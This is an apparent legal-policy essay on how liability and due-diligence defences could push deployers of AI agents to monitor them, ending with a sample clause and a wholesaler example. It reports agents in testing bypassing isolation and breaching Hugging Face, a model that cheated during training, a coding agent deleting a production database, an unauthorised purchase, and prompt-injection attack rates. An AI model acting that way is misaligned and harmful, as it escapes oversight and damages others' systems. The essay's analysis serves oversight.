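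People at OpenAI noticed warning signs but did not stop the agents before they breached Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May 2026. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the damage and let the tests resume without realising that the agents had been bypassing their isolation. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and eventually ran their own code on 41 of its production servers.

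Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI discovered its own agents' role only on 20 July, after another alert.

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but had not run it on the evaluations involved. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the incident and knew what to look for. Technical limits do less to explain the failure to act on the earlier warnings.

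OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is sensible because staff who are still unsure pause the agent instead of letting it run while they investigate further. Applying the rule to all 1,000 of the wholesaler's monthly false alarms would be expensive, so a deployer has to decide in advance which alerts are severe. Thirty minutes is also too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Anthropic's coding agent also stops automatically and has to turn to a human after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

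### Reporting incidents

Reporting has to begin inside the company. Some people at OpenAI saw its models reach the internet in May, but different people handled the July outage, and the leaders of that response did not know how significant the earlier observations were. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. A wholesaler needs the same rules on a smaller scale, so that a warehouse worker who sees a strange delivery knows whom to tell, and that person can switch off the agent.

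Reports to outsiders also help other deployers. A company that read about PocketOS could check which tokens its own agents can find. But public records need updating. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, mentions "significant data loss" but not the recovery. The incident reports that the EU's Article 26 will require should give the authorities better information than news coverage does.

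### Teams of agents

Many companies now split a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

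In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With the most capable model tested, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles, the most capable model had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the team's results on a different task.

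Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to fix the dangers they found. Differences in testing the program and in discovering and fixing dangers statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The link between these behaviours and the gap was much weaker on the news task.

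Having agents review one another's work didn't consistently close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't either. The best results came from naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and having the manager agent write a safety document for the whole team. The dissenting judges in the Greater Sudbury case also worried about spreading responsibility, in their case among companies that share a duty.

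The experiments used only Anthropic's models, on tasks designed to force a choice between safety and cost, so the size of the gap may be very different with other models or tasks. The finding still suggests that if the wholesaler had one agent to choose suppliers, another to check certificates and a third to pay, a court could usefully ask which agent was responsible for the safety of the whole order, and which employee was responsible for the agents.

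### How many companies monitor their agents

Surveys suggest that many deployers do much less than this. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that 38 percent of organisations in one survey monitored their agents' decisions from start to finish, while one in five had deployed agents with no guardrails or monitoring. A company can't monitor an agent it doesn't know about, and 82 percent of enterprises had such agents in a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals (The Paypers, *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*). Nearly two-thirds reported a security incident involving agents in the past year. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 business leaders, found that a smaller share, 21 percent, could not account for unsanctioned agent activity.

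Executives may also be more confident in their policies than their monitoring justifies. Claw Times, a second-hand source, reports a survey in which 82 percent of executives believed their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions, but only 21 percent of organisations could see what their agents were doing as they ran. If the figures are right, many organisations already comply only on paper.

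These figures are rough. Security and data-management companies, which have an interest in alarming results, paid for at least two of the surveys, and respondents may mean different things by "monitoring". Monitoring may also be improving, since SecurityBuzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight* reports that 62 percent of the business leaders in the Osterman survey planned to spend more on technology that monitors agents' actions. Still, a court should be careful about using common practice as its standard of care, because a deployer could then meet the standard by doing very little.

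### What only the developer can change

A deployer can put all seven measures in place, though it often depends on its suppliers for the tools. It can't retrain the model, but it can choose which one to use. Anthropic commissioned a test with 72 scenarios in which an attacker hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in the result, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But if the difference is anywhere near that large, the wholesaler's choice of model could matter more than many of its own precautions.

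The software around a model also affects its behaviour. In one evaluation, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that accompany its public product. A deployer that replaces its supplier's standard setup with its own could lose some of that protection without realising it.

Developers can also look for problems that deployers cannot see. OpenAI found from its training records that the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion had cheated in increasingly complex ways during training, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. A customer deploying the model could not have discovered this, and may not be able to read the model's full reasoning.

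Responsibility for preventing the PocketOS deletion can be divided in the same way. PocketOS could have used a narrower token and kept a separate backup. Only Railway could add the 48-hour delay, and only Anthropic could train its model to be less likely to delete things.

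## Which terms of a defence would produce real oversight

Each company involved in the PocketOS deletion could have prevented it in a different way. A liability rule determines which of them has a financial reason to prevent the next one. Legal scholars and campaigners disagree about whether such a rule should excuse a company that took care.

### The case against any defence

A court that allows a due-diligence defence has to decide what reasonable care is, which is hard when nobody knows how to make the most advanced AI safe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence law would push developers only to adopt well-established safety practices. Strict liability would also give them a reason to look for new ones, because they would have to pay for all the harm they cause. Courts would find strict liability easier to apply because they would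 not have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Weil responds to worries about innovation by arguing that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly.

Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a catastrophe could have happened. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost was $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each an extra $20 million. Weil accepts that such a probability would be hard to estimate and that the method fails if no smaller accident comes first. American courts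 also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages.

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model state bill that would impose strict liability without a defence. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. Developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run would pay for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, however careful they had been. The bill's premise is that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), adds that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory.

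The bill would exempt deployers from this liability but leave their liability under other laws unchanged, so it would give the wholesaler no new reason to monitor its agent. The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat the most advanced models as products and allow joint liability along the AI supply chain.

This argument is strong for developers and catastrophes. Arlen's objection that a company may avoid monitoring because it reveals violations has little force when the harm is too large to hide, but much more when a deployer's agent makes payments that no outsider examines. Many precautions that deployers lack, such as payment caps and working alerts, also already exist, so the law mainly needs to get deployers to use them.

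### The case for a defence

Slabe accepts much of Weil's argument about compensation but wants a criminal offence as well. He argues that damages only move money, while a conviction condemns the company and allows a court to order it to withdraw a model or run a supervised compliance programme. The court would also examine the company's safeguards in a public trial. Slabe describes the proposed offence as negligence in substance, with the burden of proof reversed. He would count internal use of an AI system as deployment, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing.

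*Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) would instead treat an algorithm's act as the company's own if the company controlled the algorithm and benefited from it. The company in control is the one that can test the algorithm, monitor it and switch it off. Diamantis argues that current law encourages hasty automation because a company often escapes liability when no employee was at fault. Judges created the American rule that makes companies liable for their employees' acts, so judges could extend it to algorithms without new legislation.

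Slabe's objection that safeguards would not affect guilt is unfair to this version of the proposal, which attributes only the act to the company and still requires proof of fault. The objection applies better to Diamantis's later *Employed Algorithms* (2022), which would hold a company liable as if the algorithm were a human employee, however well the company supervised it. Under that rule, the wholesaler would face Arlen's problem again.

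Ordinary negligence law already exists and imposes no liability on careful companies. It can also become stricter without new legislation because, as Lawfare explains, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. But the claimant still has to prove what the deployer did wrong, so missing logs can protect the deployer. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders.

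### Compensation without a defence, a penalty with one

A single law could combine Weil's approach to compensation with Slabe's reward for care. The deployer would always compensate the victim, and would also pay a penalty unless it proved it had taken care.

In the earlier example, where an incident causes £1 million of harm, a wholesaler that owes only compensation expects to pay £20,000 a year without monitoring and £45,000 with it, so it does not monitor. A £5 million penalty for failing to prove care raises the expected cost of not monitoring to £120,000 a year and leaves the cost with monitoring at £45,000. Any penalty above £1.25 million would make monitoring the cheaper option, provided courts can recognise monitoring.

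Unlike a full defence, this rule compensates the victims of careful companies. It also gives the wholesaler a reason to keep improving, because each further percentage-point cut in the chance of an incident saves it £5,000 a year. But the wholesaler still pays for only half of the remaining harm, because half of the incidents are never discovered. Arlen and Kraakman's composite regime would correct this by charging a careful company £2 million, twice the harm, but a judge would find it hard to explain why a company that did everything right should pay that much.

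*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes another way to help these victims, a fund that pays them without deciding who was to blame. The fund would pay sooner than a lawsuit, but it would encourage monitoring only if careless deployers had to contribute more.

Diamantis fears that strict liability would hold back innovation. A more immediate danger is that deployers will refuse honest suppliers, as some banks refuse lawful customers. The defence only reduces the incentive to do this, since even a careful wholesaler risks having to pay compensation. Judges should therefore also consider harm to outsiders when they decide which precautions were reasonable. The owner of an agent that rejects every foreign supplier has not necessarily taken reasonable care.

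### What sets off liability

Slabe's offence requires only harm, so it would cover cases that Britain's fraud offence misses, in which an agent lies unprompted. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would hold users of agents strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. That limit seems fair, but it would lead to disputes about when a risk became well known, and a deployer that ignored news about AI incidents might benefit from those disputes.

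The amount of harm needed to trigger liability matters too. A threshold of 100 deaths is suitable for catastrophes, but would give a wholesaler no reason to investigate small errors. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent bought a journalist $31 worth of eggs without permission, despite a safeguard against unauthorised purchases. Nobody would bring a case over $31, but the same fault affecting 10,000 customers would cost them $310,000 in total.

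The Future of Life Institute's bill lets courts add up harm over twelve months. A law for deployers could do the same with a much lower threshold, perhaps £10,000 a year. But a company that looks for small errors will find more of them and reach the threshold sooner. The total should therefore exclude harm from errors that the company found, corrected and compensated for within a month.

Weil's argument about near misses suggests penalising dangerous actions even when they cause little harm. Penalising deployers for near misses would probably backfire, because they could easily leave them unrecorded. Letting deployers report near misses without a penalty would be better. These predictions come from theory, though the gap in the British offence follows directly from its wording.

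### A list of steps or an open standard

A deployer that knows in advance what the law requires can budget for it. Kheterpal (2024), in *Choosing the appropriate standard of liability for Artificial Intelligence-related harms*, argues that a safe harbour would lead makers of self-driving cars to focus on safety instead of blaming drivers. Diamantis, writing about how to decide who controls an algorithm, is wary of fixed tests because he expects companies to rearrange their affairs to stay just outside any precise rule. The same could happen with monitoring. If the law required human approval for payments of £5,000 or more, the wholesaler's agent might make many payments of £4,999.

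Safe harbours based on documents are the easiest to satisfy without changing anything. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), an Illinois bill would limit developers' liability if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A company could meet the reporting condition by publishing an accurate report about an unsafe system.

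The European Parliament (2020) proposed a better kind of list in a draft regulation that never became law. The operator of an ordinary AI system could escape liability by proving that it had selected a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. The draft also presumed due care in running the system if the operator proved that it had "actually and regularly monitored" the system and had told the manufacturer about possible irregularities. Operators of high-risk systems would have had no due-diligence defence.

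This list describes activities instead of documents, which makes it harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. One of the four steps, installing updates, now needs changing because an update can alter how an agent behaves. A careful deployer should test the agent again with each update, not just install it.

The law could use such a list as a minimum and still let the court ask whether the steps were enough for the risk. This leaves some vagueness, which can lead deployers to overspend or give up. A tribunal that published its reasons, unlike the Skansen jury, would reduce that vagueness over time. The evidence for combining a list with an open standard is mostly analogy. The inspection of 35 American clean-up reports is the closest to a measurement, but the sample was small and the inspection tested paperwork.

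### Proof that the monitoring worked

A defence that requires proof that monitoring worked may demand more than people can do. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people supervising a delivery drone, notes that earlier research casts doubt on whether human oversight works as intended. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that a law demanding oversight people cannot reliably provide sets them up to fail, making the person in charge a "liability sponge" for the system's faults.

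This is a good reason to penalise the company rather than the purchasing manager, and to let the company rely on automated checks. It is also a reason to judge the monitoring by how it usually performs, not by whether it caught the incident that led to the court case.

Planted requests like those in Anthropic's experiment make this possible. Suppose someone outside the purchasing team adds 20 fake dangerous requests to the manager's queue over a year without warning him, and he has to refuse at least 18.

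| Share of dangerous requests the reviewer normally refuses | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|
| 95 percent | 92 percent |
| 70 percent | Less than 4 percent |
| 50 percent | About 1 in 5,000 |

A reviewer who notices 70 percent of dangers would still fail the test more than nine times in ten, the rate at which courts had to reject paper compliance in the earlier example. At three minutes a request, the test takes one hour of the manager's time a year. But it would have to include subtle dangers, such as a plausible forged certificate, or a manager who refuses only the obvious ones could pass. Nobody has measured whether a legal reward for passing such tests makes reviewers more attentive.

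Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would judge an algorithm by its results and count it as negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of work. Suppose that human buyers and AI agents each place half of all food orders, and that humans cause six harmful orders per 100,000 and agents cause two. The combined rate is four, so an agent that causes ten per 100,000 would be negligent. If agents later place 90 percent of orders, the combined rate falls to 2.4 and the standard becomes stricter.

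A court using this standard would not have to assess anyone's monitoring programme. The standard works best for accidents that are hard to miss, such as car crashes. A company that checks its purchasing agent's orders carefully will record more harmful ones than a company that doesn't, so it may appear more negligent. A small wholesaler would also place too few orders to give a reliable rate of harmful orders.

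### Records made at the time

If a deployer can prove its care with testimony alone, its managers can put together a neat account after the incident. Requiring records made at the time prevents this, but the records have to identify who was responsible for what. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a person who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet. The assistant brings in agents from several companies, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody recognises the one that authorised the connection.

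Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must be able to tie every action by an AI to a human principal. Their solution is a new kind of company, run by AI systems but owned by identifiable people. A deployer can use a log as a simpler way to tie its own agents' actions to a principal. Each entry should show which agent acted, which version of which model it used, what instruction it was following and for whom.

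The deployer should keep the log for as long as someone could bring a claim. The Future of Life Institute's bill would give victims six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or reasonably should have. The minimum period for keeping logs under Europe's AI Act is only six months.

The evidence for requiring records again comes by analogy from cases such as Rio Tinto Alcan's. No study compares how well companies monitor with and without such a requirement.

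Employees may reasonably worry that a company will protect itself in court by recording everything they do. The law could limit this by giving credit only for records of the agent's full activity and of the purchasing manager's decisions, including when he made them and what information he had. Recordings of his screen would not count. If he failed a planted test, the company should first check whether he had too many requests to read, because a manager who expects to be dismissed for one missed request may refuse everything.

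### Prompt reporting, and problems the company finds itself

Lawmakers could make reporting a condition of the defence, which the Canadian test does not, or reward it separately. Under the combined rule, a careful wholesaler that finds and reports a £1 million loss pays £1 million. If it conceals the loss and someone finds out, it pays £6 million. Concealment is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is below about 17 percent. At the 20 percent detection rate assumed earlier, reporting is slightly cheaper. A law aimed at better-hidden losses would need a higher penalty.

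The reporting condition should apply only when there is a loss to report. Otherwise, a company that looked carefully and found nothing would be at a disadvantage, as Arlen and Kraakman feared. The condition should cover only actual losses and unauthorised access, because reports of every alert could be too many for the authority to read.

The deadline should start when a working monitoring system would have revealed the loss, even if the company noticed later. If it started only when the company knew, companies with the worst monitoring would get the most time. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters' reporting that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised it was responsible for the breach.

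A deployer that can't prove that it monitored well but still finds and reports a loss could pay half the penalty. A larger reduction would encourage more reports but also make poor monitoring cheaper.

The evidence on self-policing under American environmental law is not very encouraging. Companies disclosed mostly paperwork violations, and the evidence that self-policing reduced pollution was strong only for facilities with clean records. The authority would therefore still need to inspect careless deployers.

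### Who picks and pays the auditor

The randomised trial in Gujarat by Duflo and colleagues is better evidence than we have for any of the other choices. Auditors reported much more honestly when plants no longer chose or paid them, although their readings still clustered just below the legal limit.

An audit of AI monitoring would be harder to check than a smoke measurement, which a second engineer can repeat, because two experts may honestly disagree about whether a company supervises its agent well. The auditor therefore needs a measure that others can repeat, such as the share of planted requests that reviewers refuse. The authority could assign an auditor to each large deployer, pay the auditor a fixed fee from a common fund and have someone else repeat a fifth of the tests.

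Audits would also need to have consequences, as they did for Gujarat's dirtiest plants. If an authority never acted on an unfavourable report about an AI agent, honest auditing might make very little difference.

### When a deployer may point to the developer

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, and the deployer responsible for organising the oversight. Psychological research suggests that both providers and deployers contribute to people's excessive trust in machines. For example, the provider may design a confusing alert screen, and the deployer decides how many alerts each employee has to read.

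Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model how a manufacturer and a user might share liability. The manufacturer chooses its AI's accuracy and price. The user decides whether to buy it and how carefully to check the situation herself, and she may overestimate its accuracy. In a model like this, putting all the liability on the user lets the manufacturer exploit her trust by spending too little on accuracy, while putting it all on the manufacturer removes her reason to check.

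A deployer should therefore have to compensate the victim first, but be able to recover the money from the developer if a hidden defect caused the harm. To recover it, the deployer would have to prove that it had monitored the agent and told the developer about earlier irregularities. The deployer would then still have a reason to monitor, which a complete exemption would remove. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts, the deployer would bear the loss, which gives it a reason to choose a developer carefully.

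This right is worth little if the developer controls the evidence or the contract. The European Parliament's draft required producers to cooperate and supply information when the operator or the victim asked. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void any contract that forces another company to cover a developer's liability under the bill. A law for deployers could borrow both terms. Neither proposal has taken effect, so the case for these terms rests on theory and analogy.

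### Small deployers

Britain's fraud offence exempts smaller organisations. For AI agents, it would be better to base a deployer's duties on how much money its agents can move and whose systems they can enter.

Penalties work less well on firms with few assets. If the wholesaler had only £1 million, compensating one victim would ruin it whether or not it had monitored, so the threat of a penalty would give it no further reason to monitor. Compulsory insurance for compensation could restore the threat, as long as the law banned insurance against the penalty. An insured wholesaler that didn't monitor would have a 2 percent chance each year of losing its £1 million to a penalty. That is an expected annual loss of £20,000, which is more than the £15,000 it would spend on monitoring.

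This would stop working if the insurer charged more to companies that discovered more incidents. In the example, monitoring raises expected claims from £20,000 to £30,000 a year. If the premium rose by the same £10,000, the wholesaler would be better off not monitoring. Insurers would have to offer a discount for good monitoring, or the authority would have to inspect small deployers occasionally.

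The European Parliament's draft made insurance compulsory for high-risk systems and capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or serious financial loss. Caps make insurance easier to price, but victims bear any loss above them.

### The choices compared

| Drafting choice | Suggested term | Expected effect on monitoring | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
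| Full defence or discount | Compensation always; no penalty if the deployer proves care | Monitoring becomes cheaper than neglect | Theory |
| Trigger | Losses above a yearly total, with or without a human crime | Small repeated errors become worth finding | Theory, and the wording of British law |
| Standard | A minimum list plus an open test | Less guesswork, with less reward for paperwork | Mostly analogy |
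| Working system | Unannounced planted requests | Inattentive review fails | People's errors measured; effect of the legal reward untested |
| Records | Made at the time and kept as long as claims are possible | Deployers keep logs, and have more reason to read them | Analogy |
| Reporting | A condition once there is a loss to report | Silence pays only if discovery is unlikely | Theory |
| Self-discovered problems | Half the penalty for a deployer that cannot prove care but reports | Looking for problems becomes safer | Measured in environmental law, with mixed results |
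| Auditors | The authority assigns them, at a fixed fee, with rechecks | Audits become more honest | Measured in a randomised trial on pollution |
| Blaming the developer | Recovery only for deployers that monitored | Deployers keep a reason to watch | Theory and analogy |
| Small deployers | Compulsory insurance for compensation, none for penalties | The penalty still matters to them | Theory |

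### A sample clause

A statute would need more definitions than this, but the main terms could fit into six paragraphs:

1. A deployer must compensate anyone who suffers a foreseeable kind of loss that its AI agent directly causes. It is no defence that the agent acted on its own.
2. If such losses exceed £10,000 in a year, the deployer must also pay a penalty of up to five times the losses. It owes no penalty if it proves that it limited what the agent could do, monitored the agent in proportion to the risk, passed unannounced tests of that monitoring and kept records at the time.
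3. A deployer loses the defence in paragraph 2 if it does not stop the harmful activity, warn the people affected and report the loss to the authority. It must report within ten working days of when it learned of the loss, or would have learned of it from working monitoring.
4. A deployer that cannot prove the care described in paragraph 2, but finds a loss itself and complies with paragraph 3, pays half the penalty.
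5. A deployer that monitored its agent may recover compensation from the developer for a defect that it could not reasonably have found. The developer must supply the relevant information, and no contract may remove these rights.
6. A deployer must insure against claims for compensation. Nobody may insure the penalty.

The penalty would be civil, because a reverse burden of proof is easier to justify when losing the case does not mean a criminal conviction. Prosecutors could still bring criminal charges for false records or deliberate concealment.

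### The wholesaler in three cases

In each case, the wholesaler's purchasing agent orders a small grower's entire lettuce crop, then cancels by mistake the morning after the harvest. The lettuce will keep for only a few days.

**No monitoring.** Nobody at the wholesaler reads the agent's messages. The grower complains by email, and the agent replies that the cancellation stands. The whole crop spoils, and the grower loses £40,000. The wholesaler owes that amount in compensation and, because it has no evidence that it took care, the full penalty of £200,000.

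The wholesaler has software that flags the cancellation within minutes, but nobody reads the alert for five days and the crop spoils. In that year's planted tests, the manager refused only eight of the 20 requests, and the directors did nothing about it. The defence fails because the records show that the monitoring did not work.

The penalty should be no higher than in the first case, and could be somewhat lower if the software had prevented other losses. Punishing this wholesaler more severely than one with no alerts, because it had a warning, would give other deployers a reason to switch their alerts off. If the judge set the penalty at £150,000, the wholesaler would pay £190,000 in total.

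**Working monitoring and prompt disclosure.** The manager reads the alert that afternoon, freezes the agent and reinstates the order. The delay still costs the grower £12,000. The wholesaler pays this and reports the loss to the authority a week later. It owes no penalty because its reviewers refused 19 of the 20 planted requests that year and its log records who did what.

The log also records that the developer updated the model the night before and that the agent began to misread delivery dates afterwards. The wholesaler can ask the developer for details of the update and try to recover the £12,000. The developer's best reply would be that a careful deployer would have tested the agent again before letting it cancel orders.
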